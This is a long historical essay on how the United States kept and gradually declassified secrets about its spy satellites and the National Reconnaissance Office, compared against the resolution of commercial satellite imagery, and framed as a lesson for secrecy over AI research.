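# The declassification of American spy satellites and what it suggests about secrecy over AI

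## What was secret about American spy satellites?

The United States has photographed other countries from orbit since August 1960, when a satellite in its CORONA programme first sent exposed film back to Earth. In September 1961 it set up the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) to build and operate such satellites. The government did not admit that it took photographs from space until 1978, or that the NRO existed until 1992. It ordered the release of the CORONA photographs in 1995, when private companies were beginning to sell detailed satellite images of their own.

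The American government kept several secrets about its spy satellites, for different reasons. It gave some of them up decades apart and still keeps others. This complicates a common reading of these dates, which is that secrecy ended because private capability had made it pointless. If that reading is right, the case bears on artificial intelligence, where private companies train the most capable models and a government that classified the research might end up guarding something its rivals could buy or download.

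### How classification works

American presidents set the rules for government secrets by executive order. The current rules are in the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the system from within the National Archives, confirms this in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). Earlier orders governed the satellites of the 1960s, but officials already used the same three labels: Confidential, Secret and Top Secret.

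Under the 2009 order an official may classify a piece of information only when four conditions hold:

- The official must have the authority to classify. It belongs to the president, the vice president, agency heads whom the president designates, and officials to whom these delegate it in writing.
- The government must own or control the information, or have produced or commissioned it.
- The information must fall into one of eight categories. Intelligence sources and methods are in the list, and so are scientific and technological matters relating to national security.
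- The official must have reason to expect that disclosure would damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage.

The classification level also depends on how much damage disclosure is expected to cause. Information is Confidential if the expected damage is ordinary, Secret if it is serious, and Top Secret if it is "exceptionally grave damage." The order forbids officials from classifying basic scientific research not clearly related to national security, or classifying anything in order to avoid embarrassment or restrain competition.

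Officials are supposed to declassify information once it no longer meets the test for classification. The person who classified it can do this, as can that person's successor or supervisor, or someone with delegated authority. The Director of National Intelligence can also declassify information about intelligence sources and methods. Historically valuable records are automatically declassified after 25 years unless the agency exempts them, for instance because their release would impair an intelligence method still in use. Exemptions can keep information secret for decades longer. The NRO's *Review and Redaction Guide For Automatic Declassification Of 25-Year-Old Information* (2015), for example, was itself Top Secret, with a declassification date at the end of 2063. Members of the public can request a review and appeal a refusal, but according to ISOO, over 1,200 appeals were waiting in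 August 2026, more than half of them because an agency had missed a deadline.

Two rules allow a government to keep something officially secret when every interested person already knows it. Leaked information remains classified, even after a newspaper has printed it, until an authorised official decides otherwise. An agency may also refuse to confirm or deny that it holds certain records when their existence is itself classified.

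The government puts its most sensitive material in compartments, which even someone with a Top Secret clearance needs separate approval to see. *Secrecy and U.S. Satellite Reconnaissance, 1958-1976*, by the intelligence historian Jeffrey Richelson (2007), describes the two compartments that covered satellites. President Dwight Eisenhower created TALENT-KEYHOLE in August 1960 to protect the photographs, and made five senior officials personally responsible for approving each person in their departments who would see them. BYEMAN, which dates from 1961, protected the design, sensors and capabilities of the satellites themselves, with a separate codeword for each programme.

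The compartments hindered work inside the government. In January 1962 a Defense Department representative at the centre that interpreted the photographs complained that the rules kept information about a new CORONA camera from other organisations that would have to read its pictures, such as the Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's nuclear bomber and missile force. Without that information, they could not prepare to read the pictures. The representative thought a doubtful security rule had already harmed national security.

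### Four layers

The two compartments separated the pictures from the machines. Two broader secrets lay over both of them, so that the government was hiding four things:

1. That the activity exists, meaning that the United States photographs other countries from space at all. Officials called this the "fact of" satellite reconnaissance. "Fact of" declassification is an official admission that something exists, with all details about it still secret.
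2. Which organisation runs it: the NRO, down to its name.
3. Programme data, meaning the technical, managerial and historical details of a satellite system.
4. The images.

A government can declassify one of these secrets and keep the others, because each does a different kind of harm if disclosed. Programme data help an adversary hide things or build decoys. An image shows what the camera can see and where it was pointing. Admitting the activity gives away almost no technical information, and the objection to it was diplomatic, because other governments might feel obliged to respond.

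### How a film-return satellite worked

CORONA, the first of these systems, gives an idea of what the programme data were. *Corona Comes in From the Cold* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1995) describes the hardware. A Thor rocket took off from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, and its upper stage, the Agena, carried the camera into a polar orbit about 100 nautical miles (185 kilometres) up. Other early satellites spun to stay stable, which was unsuitable for photography, so the Agena held itself steady by sensing the horizon and firing small jets of cold gas. As the Earth turned underneath, the camera exposed film while sweeping from side to side across the line of flight, and a mechanism offset the satellite's own motion.

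The film then returned to Earth in a capsule, which separated from the satellite, fired a small rocket to slow down, fell through the atmosphere behind a heat shield and opened a parachute. Over the Pacific, an aircraft trailing a hook caught the parachute in mid-air and reeled the capsule in. If the aircraft missed, ships could recover the capsule from the sea. CIA officers developed the film, and photo interpreters searched it.

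According to the CIA's *About CORONA*, the first 13 CORONA missions returned no usable pictures. The fourteenth, on 18 August 1960, photographed more Soviet territory than all 24 missions over the country by the U-2, the spy plane the United States had relied on until then. The smallest details visible in the early pictures were 35 to 40 feet (11 to 12 metres) across. By the last flight, in May 1972, they were six to ten feet (about two to three metres) across, and the film load had grown from ten pounds to eighty. CORONA covered wide areas, but often in too little detail to show what a weapon or a building was for, so in 1960 Eisenhower also approved GAMBIT, a satellite that took sharper pictures. A third film system, HEXAGON, followed.

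The photographs mattered because American estimates of Soviet strength had been poor. In the late 1950s US intelligence believed that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in bombers and long-range missiles. The CIA reports that within months of the first success, its interpreters had established that the Soviet Union was well behind in developing a workable intercontinental missile. Similar photographs later let American negotiators sign limits on nuclear weapons that they could check without sending inspectors.

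The public knew the launches as Discoverer, a scientific satellite project that was partly real and did fly mice. The cover story helped keep Soviet commanders from learning that a camera was overhead, so they had no reason to put out decoys. Secrecy inside the programme could be nearly as strict. James Plummer, who managed CORONA at Lockheed, the main contractor, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that engineers had to solve the satellite's temperature problems without being told what was inside the shell. Eisenhower ordered that the first pictures be kept secret, but the workers were told to destroy the capsule, and they broke it to pieces.

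The cover story outlasted the satellites. In January 1974, after the last CORONA flight, an NRO staff officer checked a historical description of the August 1960 mission. The officer noted in the NRO's *Discoverer XIV* (1974) that the capsule had not carried the scientific data the description mentioned.

### How an open programme became a secret one

CORONA was secret from the start, but the existence of American satellite reconnaissance was not. The Air Force publicly discussed its own programme, SAMOS. *Out of the Black* (Richelson, 2008) describes this openness. Eisenhower had insisted that SAMOS stay unclassified, although its operations, its pictures and any work on sharper cameras would be secret. When the Air Force reorganised the project in August 1960, the trade magazine *Aviation Week* reported the changes. The Pentagon's unclassified telephone directory for April 1961 listed the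 office in charge, with a subheading for "Satellite Reconnaissance".

By then the policy was already changing. On 1 May 1960 the Soviet Union had shot down a U-2 and captured its pilot, Francis Gary Powers, and Eisenhower had stopped flights over Soviet territory. Officials feared that satellites would be next, but they disagreed about what would make an attack more likely. Richard Leghorn, whose company made the CORONA camera, had argued in 1959 that the danger was secrecy, because it associated the satellites with espionage, which he thought was the worst possible political context for them. An intelligence estimate of August 1960 concluded the opposite, that the Soviet leadership would have to react if the United States acknowledged the programme. This argument was more about saving face than about withholding information, since the Soviet government could guess what was passing overhead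 and might let the matter go so long as nobody said so in public.

President John F. Kennedy took the second view, against the advice of some of his staff. In January 1961, within a week of his inauguration, the Pentagon's press chief outlined a "severe reduction" in what the public would hear about the next SAMOS launch. By the autumn the Defense Department had stopped acknowledging such launches. In March 1962 it classified the details of all military space programmes at Secret or above. Richelson quotes the administration's justification that "at night all cats are grey", meaning that a few secret launches among many public ones would be easy to identify as spy satellites.

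The NRO was created in the same months, though secrecy was not the main reason. The CIA and the Air Force were running rival programmes, and presidential advisers wanted one body to coordinate them. On 6 September 1961, a letter from the deputy secretary of defense to the head of the CIA set up the NRO and a National Reconnaissance Program, which covered both satellites and spy flights under a single security system. As Richelson (2000) recounts, an Air Force official and a CIA official ran the NRO jointly until a single director took over in 1962. A memo of 14 June 1963, apparently from the CIA's security office, classified the NRO's name as Secret and the existence of the national programme as Top Secret. It also explained how to mention the office's staff and leaders in unclassified papers without using either term.

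It is hard to judge whether the silence protected the satellites. Soviet protests about space espionage died down once the Soviet Union had its own reconnaissance satellites, which it would presumably have launched whatever the Americans admitted.

### A secret in the newspapers

Specialists and reporters knew throughout the 1960s that American satellites took photographs, but they did not know about the NRO. Its name first appeared in print on 22 January 1971, in a *New York Times* article that mentioned it so briefly that nobody followed it up. In 1973 a congressional report named the office by mistake, and on 9 December the *Washington Post* ran a long article headlined "A $1.5 Billion Secret in Sky". The NRO wrote a 33-page Top Secret rebuttal, evidently for members of Congress who might be worried about its costs.

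A cable sent three days after the article allowed the Pentagon's press office to confirm, if a reporter asked, that the NRO existed and that a senior Air Force civilian directed it. The press office did so for several years. Yet the government did not regard this as declassification, and everyone who held a clearance still had to treat the name as secret. The NRO drafted a press release acknowledging its own existence but shelved it in February 1974. John McLucas, its director in the early 1970s, had already raised the idea of making the NRO public with Richard Helms, then head of the CIA. McLucas remembered that Helms feared a "slippery slope" from harmless disclosures to damaging ones.

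By 1979 the CIA director, Stansfield Turner, wanted to declassify the name as part of a wider reform, and the papers for that reform included an admission that the terms "fail to meet the test of classification". The reform never took effect. One official complained that someone at the NRO who was supposed to be helping was "just stalling and doing nothing".

In 1980 a consultant, Abraham Wagner, sent the NRO a paper on the options for declassifying its existence. He noted on the first page that the Pentagon would, at the time, confirm that the office existed. The NRO's deputy director, Donald Haas, apparently circled that sentence, and afterwards the Pentagon stopped confirming it. Richelson, who tells the story, infers that a paper about openness may have produced more secrecy. The evidence is the circled sentence and the order of events, so he could be wrong, but the change in practice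 is clear enough. In 1991 Turner, long retired, had to write "Satellite Reconnaissance Agency" in the journal *Foreign Affairs* because the real name was still classified.

The name remained officially secret until the government acknowledged it in September 1992, more than 21 years after it first appeared in a national newspaper.

### Carter's admission

The government declassified the "fact of" satellite photography earlier, because of arms control. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the first SALT agreements, which limited their nuclear arsenals. Each side would check on the other with its own equipment and promised not to interfere with the other's. The treaty called this equipment "national technical means". The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* notes that this was a euphemism for spy satellites, including the NRO's. Kennedy's original worry had lost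 much of its force, because the Soviet Union had agreed in writing not to interfere with American spy satellites, even though the United States still did not admit to having them.

The euphemism was awkward at home because the administration had to persuade Congress and the public that it would catch Soviet cheating, but could not say how. Richelson (2007), in *Declassifying the “Fact of” Satellite Reconnaissance*, follows the argument through six years of memos. In June 1972 the defense secretary, Melvin Laird, recommended admitting to satellite reconnaissance, which he pointed out was already widely known. Two aides to Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, advised against it, and Kissinger refused. In 1974 the CIA's director, William Colby, complained that officials facing questions about verification had to either break the rules or look evasive. James Schlesinger,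 by then defense secretary, replied that there was little to gain and much to lose. The proposal failed that year and again in 1976 and 1977.

A second agreement, SALT II, led the government to acknowledge the satellites. In August 1978 the secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, and the head of the arms control agency, Paul Warnke, pressed President Jimmy Carter to do so. Vance's deputy described the audience as people who "want SALT but worry about Soviet cheating". Turner thought an admission just before the trial of William Kampiles might hurt the prosecution, but the Justice Department disagreed. Kampiles, a former CIA employee, had sold Soviet intelligence the manual for the KH-11, a newer reconnaissance satellite, while American officials still could not tell voters that such satellites existed. Carter approved the change on 21 September, and on 1 October 1978, in a speech at the Kennedy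 Space Center, he said publicly that the United States operated photographic reconnaissance satellites. The U.S. Naval Institute Proceedings (1980) also attributed the speech to preparation for the coming Senate fight over SALT II.

The State Department surveyed the reactions two weeks later and found that the harm some had feared had not occurred. A November memo to Turner noted that the admission had also failed in its aim of calming public worry about SALT, as the CIA had predicted. Supporters and opponents of the admission had both overestimated the effect of officially confirming what people already believed.

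The admission was also very narrow. Three days before the speech, the NRO's *Declassification of "Fact Of" Photographic Satellite Reconnaissance* (1978) warned staff that the office was "still not officially admissible". The CIA was meanwhile drawing up a plan to keep protecting the satellites' technology, operations and products. Some officials had argued that nobody would be persuaded without photographs, but the State Department decided that releasing any needed much more study, and the images stayed secret. Even the "fact of" was disclosed in stages. The government did not acknowledge until 1987 that its satellites could deliver pictures almost immediately, or until 1996 that other satellites intercepted signals. Carter had, in effect, returned to the position Eisenhower took on SAMOS in 1960, which was to acknowledge the activity but keep the details secret.

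Commercial competition cannot explain any of this, because there was none in 1978. Detailed pictures from orbit remained what the Los Angeles Times' *When Satellites Look Down on Us, They Offer Good Options* called a "closed shop" until France launched its SPOT satellite in 1986.

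## When did images on open sale match the secret ones?

If private capability made satellite secrecy pointless, there should be a date by which anyone with money could buy pictures as sharp as the ones the NRO was hiding. The date depends on the camera, because the NRO flew cameras of very different quality. Their names began with KH, for KEYHOLE. CORONA satellites carried the KH-1 through the KH-4B, GAMBIT carried the KH-7 and later the KH-8, and HEXAGON carried the KH-9. A secret camera reaches commercial parity when images on open sale are as detailed as its own. The KH-1 reached commercial parity in the late 1980s, but the KH-8, which first flew in 1966, still has not.

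### Film and pixels

Resolution is the size of the smallest detail an image shows, so a smaller figure means a sharper image. It is measured differently for film and digital cameras, so comparing the two sets of figures directly usually gives the wrong dates.

To measure the resolution of its film cameras, the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) laid out test targets on the ground in the United States and photographed them from orbit. Its *Imagery Resolution Assessment and Reporting Standard (IRARS) for Tribar Resolution* (1974) describes the method. Each target has groups of three parallel bars, with gaps as wide as the bars, and the groups get steadily smaller. An analyst looks for the smallest group in which the bars are still distinct. The resolution is the width of one bar plus one gap in that group, so a camera with a resolution of one foot can separate bars six inches wide.

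A digital image is a grid of square pixels, each a single shade. Its quoted resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers. But showing a bar and a gap takes at least two pixels, so an image with one-metre pixels has a resolution of two metres at best by the film measure. A film figure must therefore be halved to compare it with a digital one.

Auelmann, in *Corona KH-4B Satellites*, works this through for CORONA's last camera. Its film could record 160 pairs of lines in a millimetre, which makes each line 0.003125 millimetres wide. That is the film's equivalent of a pixel. The lens had a focal length of 0.61 metres, and the ground was 156 kilometres away when the satellite was at its lowest. Objects on the ground were larger than their images on the film by the ratio of those two distances:

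- 156,000 m ÷ 0.61 m ≈ 256,000
- 0.003125 mm × 256,000 ≈ 0.8 m for one line (the digital measure)
- 2 × 0.8 m = 1.6 m for a line and a gap (the film measure)

The result of 1.6 metres is a little over five feet. *Declassified Satellite Imagery*, the US Geological Survey's guide to the film it now sells, gives the official figure as six feet. The lens also added some blur, and when Auelmann allows for that, the equivalent pixel grows from 0.8 to about 1.07 metres.

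Even this is a rough guide. Halving makes digital cameras look slightly better than they are, because real bars seldom line up with the pixel grid. But pixel size doesn't measure contrast or blur, where digital cameras tend to do better. Auelmann compares a KH-4B photograph of the Washington Monument from September 1967 with one that Ikonos, a commercial satellite, took in January 2001. The two have nearly the same equivalent pixel size, but the Ikonos picture is visibly sharper.

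The official resolution figures also reflect good conditions. Galiatsatos (2009) lists the KH-4B's resolution as anything from 1.8 to 7.6 metres. Under the NRO's own standard, managers were never to accept a single value as typical of a camera, because weather, vibration, contrast and the person reading the target all affected the measured resolution. Analysts made more than 20,000 target readings for each HEXAGON mission. So any date given for when images on open sale matched the secret ones could be off by a few years.

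### From Landsat to Ikonos

The United States began selling civil images from orbit in 1972, when it launched Landsat. The first Landsat's images had pixels about 80 metres across, fine enough to map forests and coastlines but too coarse to show most buildings.

Secrecy was one reason civil images stayed coarse. A panel of mapping specialists had proposed making detailed maps with film cameras in orbit. The surveying proceedings *XVIIIth Congress (Part B4)* report that the panel's report encroached on the intelligence agencies' work and remained classified until 1980. A camera based on the panel's recommendations finally flew on the Space Shuttle in October 1984.

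In the same year Congress passed a law that handed Landsat's operation to a private contractor and let other companies apply for licences to fly their own satellites. No industry appeared. *Secrets for Sale*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Dehqanzada and Florini, 2000), attributes this partly to a rule that operators had to sell every image to any buyer at the same price. Many customers only wanted pictures that their competitors could not get.

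France's SPOT satellite, with ten-metre pixels, followed in 1986. That April, after the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant, the White House received pictures from the secret KH-11. Less than 24 hours later, the American network ABC broadcast Landsat images of the burning reactor, and other broadcasters soon had images from SPOT. These images were far less detailed than the KH-11's, but the government was no longer alone in having satellite pictures of the site.

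The next improvement came from Soviet spy satellites. In the late 1980s the Soviet Union began selling photographs from a military camera, the KFA-1000. Its best resolution was about 20 feet (six metres), according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. After the Soviet collapse, Russian firms offered two-metre pictures from the KVR-1000, a camera built for Soviet intelligence. The Los Angeles Times' *For Sale* describes three Russian and Belarusian officials at a scientific conference in Pasadena in February 1993, displaying a detailed satellite photograph of the Washington area and a sign advertising previously classified images. By 1997 a picture of a two-kilometre square cost $300, according to a price sheet summarised in Pike's *Space Information* (1997).

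American companies were still waiting for permission. A California firm, WorldView, filed the first application for a high-resolution satellite in July 1992. That October the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act removed the pricing rule, so a company could sell an image to a single customer and charge what it liked. The company still had to make the unprocessed data available to the government of any country it photographed.

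Officials were still reluctant to grant licences after the law passed. Reason's *Pix in Space* (1994) reported that the Bush administration licensed only WorldView, and that the CIA blocked further licences early in Bill Clinton's presidency because it feared that terrorists or hostile governments would buy the pictures. Several agencies suggested banning private satellites and selling declassified government photographs instead. According to the opening statement at a Senate Intelligence Committee hearing in late 1993, the government had issued no new licences since June and a large foreign customer was losing patience. Landsat 6 had just failed to reach orbit, and French and Indian sellers were reportedly pursuing its customers.

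Clinton ended the deadlock with a directive on 9 March 1994. Officials were now to look favourably on an application if images of that quality were already on sale, or planned for sale, on the world market. The file on The White House's *US Policy on Foreign Access to Remote Sensing Space Capabilities* (1994) includes a memo in which Samuel Berger, the deputy national security adviser, explained the change to the president. Berger wrote that the American lead was eroding and that "fewer intelligence sources and methods remain truly sensitive", which made it harder to justify withholding exports on security grounds.

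This supports the popular account, since a senior official was telling the president that the spread of a technology had weakened the case for controlling it. But Berger was arguing for letting companies sell new pictures and equipment, and his memo did not propose releasing any secret pictures. It listed Russia, France, China, Japan and the European Space Agency as competitors, and in satellite imaging these were mostly state programmes.

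Money mattered at least as much. The press statement in the Clinton Presidential Library's *PDD/NSC-23* (1994) valued the world market at nearly $400 million and expected it to exceed $2 billion by the end of the decade. The White House also hoped the policy would help defence firms find civilian customers.

On 24 September 1999 an American company, Space Imaging, launched Ikonos, the first commercial satellite with a resolution of about one metre. QuickBird, launched in 2001 by the company that became DigitalGlobe, improved this to about 0.6 metres. The same company's WorldView-3, launched in 2014, has pixels of about 0.3 metres, and the sharpest satellite images regularly sold in 2026 have a similar resolution.

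### Parity, camera by camera

The table runs from the coarsest images to the sharpest, with every film figure halved to give an equivalent pixel size. *Lifting the Veil on NRO Satellite Systems and Ground Stations* (Richelson, 2012) gives the figures for the KH-1, KH-4B and KH-7. The range for the KH-9 is the usual estimate. For the KH-8 there is only a general indication, in the NRO's 1974 standard covering GAMBIT and HEXAGON, that high resolution was by then measured in inches.

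| Camera or satellite | Access | First images | Quoted resolution | Equivalent pixel | Commercial parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat 1 | Open | 1972 | 80 m (pixel) | 80 m | |
| SPOT 1 | Open | 1986 | 10 m (pixel) | 10 m | |
| KH-1 (CORONA) | Secret | 1960 | 40 ft (film) | 6 m | Late 1980s |
| KFA-1000 (Soviet) | Open | Sold from late 1980s | 20 ft (film) | 3 m | |
| KVR-1000 (Russian) | Open | Sold from about 1992 | 2 m (film) | 1 m | |
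| KH-4B (CORONA) | Secret | 1967 | 6 ft (film) | 0.9 m | Nearly by 1993, clearly by 1999 |
| Ikonos | Open | 1999 | 0.8–1 m (pixel) | 0.8–1 m | |
| KH-7 (GAMBIT), early | Secret | 1963 | 4 ft (film) | 0.6 m | 2001 |
| QuickBird | Open | 2001 | 0.6 m (pixel) | 0.6 m | |
| KH-7 (GAMBIT), late | Secret | 1966 | 2 ft (film) | 0.3 m | About 2014 |
| WorldView-3 | Open | 2014 | 0.3 m (pixel) | 0.3 m | |
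| KH-9 (HEXAGON) | Secret | 1971 | 1–2 ft (film) | 0.15–0.3 m | About 2014 at two feet, not yet at one foot |
| KH-8 (GAMBIT) | Secret | 1966 | Inches (film) | Under 0.15 m | Not yet |

Without the conversion, several of these dates come out too early. SPOT's ten metres is only about 20 metres by the film measure, which is coarser than the KH-1's 40 feet (12 metres), but without converting it SPOT would appear sharper. Similarly, QuickBird would appear to match the late KH-7 in 2001, about 13 years too early. *Opening the Cold War Sky to the Public* (McDonald 1995) puts the resolution of the first CORONA pictures at eight metres instead of twelve. The Soviet photographs were sharper than either figure, so the date for the KH-1 is still the late 1980s.

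The KH-4B matters most for the popular account because it took the best CORONA photographs. When images on open sale matched it depends on what the Russian sellers meant by two metres. If they meant the resolution of the film, as one would expect from a film camera, pictures almost as sharp as CORONA's best were on sale by early 1993. If they meant the pixel size of a scanned copy, nobody matched the KH-4B until Ikonos. McDonald, who represented the CIA director at the National War College, thought in 1995 that Russian images were generally no better than 2.5 metres and that CORONA's were still ahead. In any case, the near-equivalent on the market came from the old Soviet intelligence services, and no American company had a satellite of this quality in orbit when the government acknowledged the NRO in 1992 or ordered the release of the CORONA photographs in 1995.

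The delay was also longer for the better cameras. Open images took a little under 30 years to match the KH-1, 38 years to match the early KH-7 and about 48 to match the late KH-7. Part of the reason is altitude. A film satellite only had to last days or weeks, so it could orbit at around 150 kilometres despite the drag from the atmosphere. A commercial satellite has to stay up for years to earn back its cost, so it usually flies several times higher and needs a much better telescope to see the same detail. For some of this time, American licences also limited the sharpness of images on sale.

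Secret images still show finer detail than commercial ones, and a lot of the intelligence value is in that detail. Dehqanzada and Florini reproduce a list of the resolution an analyst needs for different tasks. Detecting a vehicle takes a resolution of about 1.5 metres, recognising its general type 0.6 metres and identifying it precisely 0.3 metres. Technical analysis of a vehicle or an aircraft takes 4.5 centimetres. They add that by most accounts the spy satellites of 2000 could resolve a few centimetres. The spy cameras that commercial satellites have matched were all obsolete by then, and the government had newer ones.

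### What a resolution figure leaves out

A month-old image, however sharp, is of little use for finding out where an army is today. In 1999 the existing commercial satellites took between one and 24 days to capture an image of a given place, and customers then waited from two days to more than four weeks for delivery. The operators of the next generation promised to cut the whole process to between 25 and 40 hours. AFCEA, a professional association for military communications and intelligence, also reported concern that gaps of several days between passes limit an image's value at any resolution.

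The Russian pictures were especially slow to arrive. According to eoPortal, a reference site on satellites, the KVR-1000's operators recovered its film only at the end of each mission. That made it comparable in speed to CORONA, whose pictures also couldn't be seen until its film capsules came down, but not to the KH-11, which had been sending pictures down electronically since the 1970s.

CORONA also covered much more ground than the commercial satellites. A single KH-4B frame took in a strip about 218 kilometres long and 14 wide, which Auelmann calculates as more than four billion equivalent pixels. The camera recorded image lines over 30 times faster than the commercial digital satellites Auelmann used for comparison. CORONA could search a whole country for unknown missile sites, while Ikonos customers generally had to give a target's coordinates first. Each Ikonos image cost thousands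 of dollars, so few buyers other than governments and large companies could afford to follow a whole region.

Darkness and cloud stop both film and ordinary digital cameras, but a radar satellite supplies its own illumination and can work through either. The United States flew an experimental one in 1964 and, as Richelson notes, launched the first of a secret operational type in December 1988. As late as October 1999, the only high-resolution radar images on open sale came from Canada's RADARSAT-1, at eight metres. The dates in the table don't cover radar, so parity there has to be dated separately.

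Buyers also had to interpret the images correctly. During the Chernobyl accident, several news organisations misread their satellite pictures and reported that two reactors had melted down, when only one had. In 1998 *Newsweek* published a picture of what it took to be the site of India's nuclear tests, with a hole where one of the bombs had gone off. The picture was more than five years old, and the hole was an animal pen. One speaker at a Carnegie conference in 1999 put government analysts' error rate in their first three years on the job at 90 percent. But agencies, unlike newspapers on a deadline, could train analysts for years and have colleagues check their work.

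### What the companies owed to governments

Governments were involved in nearly every part of private satellite imaging, though the popular account treats private capability as something that arose outside government and that governments could only react to.

The technology behind the images on sale came largely from secret programmes. Lockheed Martin, Ball Aerospace and Northrop Grumman had all worked on classified American reconnaissance, and after the Cold War the American government let them offer their expertise to commercial satellite companies. The Russian images came from an intelligence camera. Israel let a joint venture, West Indian Space, use its spy satellite technology. In France, the space agency operated SPOT and a company sold the pictures.

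The business was also too expensive and uncertain to succeed easily without government money. Dehqanzada and Florini estimated that a company had to spend between $97 million and $497 million on a satellite, its launch, insurance and ground stations before it earned anything. They expected defence and intelligence agencies to account for nearly half of sales of high-resolution images in the short term. The American mapping agency was buying only about $5 million worth of images a year in the late 1990s, but the intelligence community planned to spend $1 billion over five years to buy commercial images and learn to use them. The Air Force put up to $30 million into a satellite project with a commercial partner, and the Navy put about $60 million into another.

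Other governments also helped pay for commercial satellites. Canada contributed 225 million of the 305 million Canadian dollars needed to build RADARSAT-2 and was repaid in images. Israel agreed to buy every picture that West Indian Space took of the Middle East for eight years. The contract gave the company a guaranteed income and kept the pictures away from Israel's neighbours.

Private demand fell well short of the hopes of 1994. Dehqanzada and Florini put the market at $139 million in 1998, a fraction of what the White House had forecast, though the two figures probably did not cover the same things. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Remote Sensing by Satellite* described the industry as growing but less successful than its early supporters had expected. Satellite Today's *New Policy Buoys Remote Sensing* (2003) reported that by May 2003 Space Imaging had laid off workers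 and DigitalGlobe was struggling to build a business on one satellite. Washington helped the industry again with the White House's *U.S. Commercial Remote Sensing Policy* (2003), which replaced the 1994 directive and told government agencies to rely on commercial images as far as was practical.

The dependence has lasted. In September 2025, Breaking Defense's *House Intel Committee props up FY26 funding for NRO commercial imagery buys* reported that the NRO spends about $400 million a year on commercial images and related studies. When the White House proposed to cut that spending, critics warned of economic havoc in the industry, and the House Intelligence Committee voted to restore the money. In support, Representative Seth Moulton argued that buying commercial images frees the government's best satellites for "the tasks that only they can perform".

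## Why did the United States acknowledge its satellite agency in 1992?

The director of the National Reconnaissance Office pushed for the acknowledgement, mainly because the armed forces had begun to depend on its satellites and could not easily deal with an office that officially did not exist. The Senate Intelligence Committee also wanted it, and a panel of outside advisers recommended it. Commercial satellites barely appear in the record. Officials had made most of the 1992 arguments in the 1970s, without success.

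### The failed attempts

The first known paper on whether to acknowledge the NRO is a memo to the CIA director from about the summer of 1973, some months before a *Washington Post* article made the office widely known. The memo was about how the office should be managed. According to Richelson, it covered the pros and cons of openly acknowledging the NRO and came with a draft charter, including wording to add if the government declassified the office. The National Security Council never issued the charter.

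By the following year the name was public, and a security review by the NRO (1974) considered what to do about it. The reviewers set out seven levels of disclosure, from continued silence to taking the whole programme out of its compartments, with arguments for and against each. Declassifying only the name would bring the rules into line with what people already knew, and would stop the teasing about a policy that protected non-secrets. But staff would not know whether they could admit where they worked, and reporters and foreign spies would have a starting point. All of Congress would learn of activities that only a few committee chairmen then followed. The reviewers also feared that if the NRO's budget went through normal procedures, its management would have to as well, which would take much more time and money.

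These last two objections had little to do with the Soviet Union. *Congress and the National Reconnaissance Office* (Laurie, 2001), an official history, describes an agency with unusual freedom. Its programme managers reported straight to the director, skipped the staff reviews required of other military projects, and kept paperwork to a minimum. Most of those involved thought this was why the satellites had succeeded, and secrecy kept away people who might have wanted to change it.

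The reviewers still recommended declassifying the name. James Plummer, the former CORONA manager at Lockheed who was now the NRO's director, agreed, although he opposed admitting to satellite photography. A congressional report had already printed the name, so in February 1974 the CIA dropped its legal objection to the name's appearing in *The CIA and the Cult of Intelligence*, a book co-written by Victor Marchetti, a former CIA officer. By the summer of 1974, the reviewers, Plummer and the CIA all thought the name could be released, but it remained classified for another 18 years.

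The proposal may have suffered because it was attached to a broader one. When the heads of the intelligence agencies met to discuss the review on 11 July, William Colby, the CIA director, opened by saying that he wanted to admit that the United States used reconnaissance satellites, and the argument was about that. The head of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, warned that admitting to photography would lead to questions about satellites that intercepted signals. The arms control agency saw nothing to gain. The representative of the Defense Intelligence Agency was in favour, partly because he thought the admission could act as a "lightning rod", drawing attention away from more sensitive work. Neither proposal was adopted.

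In 1979 Hans Mark, then the NRO's director, suggested declassifying the agency's existence. Officials under the CIA director, Stansfield Turner, agreed that the name did not meet the standard for classification, and Turner discussed the idea with the defense secretary in October. But Turner had made the change part of a plan to replace several systems of compartments, including the two for satellites, with a single one called APEX. Both the plan and the proposed declassification lapsed when he left office.

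Abraham Wagner's 1980 paper was a "devil's advocate" exercise. Afterwards, the Pentagon stopped confirming that the NRO existed. The official who passed the paper to the NRO's leaders did not find it persuasive, but expected them to use it to help block declassification. On 1 March 1981 the *New York Times* reported that the new administration was considering acknowledging the agency. Wagner wrote the same day to suggest planning for this, but a Pentagon staff officer told his superior that the newspaper was trying to bait the government into releasing information that reporters could use.

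Hardly anyone in these exchanges argued that the name was still unknown. The opponents worried that disclosing it would lead to one question after another. Richard Helms, the CIA director before Colby's immediate predecessor, had feared this "slippery slope" in the early 1970s, and proving that the name itself was harmless did not address that fear.

### From the panel to the press release

Martin Faga became director of the NRO in September 1989, after 12 years on the staff of the House Intelligence Committee. In the NRO's *Mr Martin Faga Interviewed by Gerald Haines* (1996), he said he had arrived believing that the office should be acknowledged. His time in Congress had also given him a useful connection to Dick Cheney, a former member of the committee who, as defense secretary, chose him for the job.

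He also needed the support of Robert Gates, who became CIA director in late 1991 and was promising more openness. In his 1992 testimony on the Kennedy assassination files (CIA, *Hearing on HJ Res 454*), Gates described a new unit he had created to declassify historical documents.

In March 1992 Gates asked a task force led by Robert Fuhrman, a former chief operating officer of Lockheed, to examine the NRO's future. Congress was considering bills to reorganise the intelligence agencies, and the panel's instructions, quoted in The Black Vault's *DCI Task Force on the National Reconnaissance Office, Final Report*, included advising on the issues those bills raised. The panel's April report dealt mostly with the NRO's role, organisation and office locations, but it also recommended declassifying the fact that the NRO existed.

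The panel was probably not fully independent. Faga recalled that the group Gates appointed to study the NRO's organisation was "very open to suggestions" from him. The interview transcript gives that group a different name, so he may have meant another panel, but the description fits Fuhrman's.

Planning started at once. On 1 May a memo recorded guidance from the NRO's board of directors on moving from a covert organisation to an overt one. The guidance covered how to describe the mission in public, which officials to name, and how to handle requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. Three days later the NRO's security and legal staff received lists of problems to solve. On 20 May someone at the NRO requested an assessment, apparently from the State Department, of how foreign governments would react.

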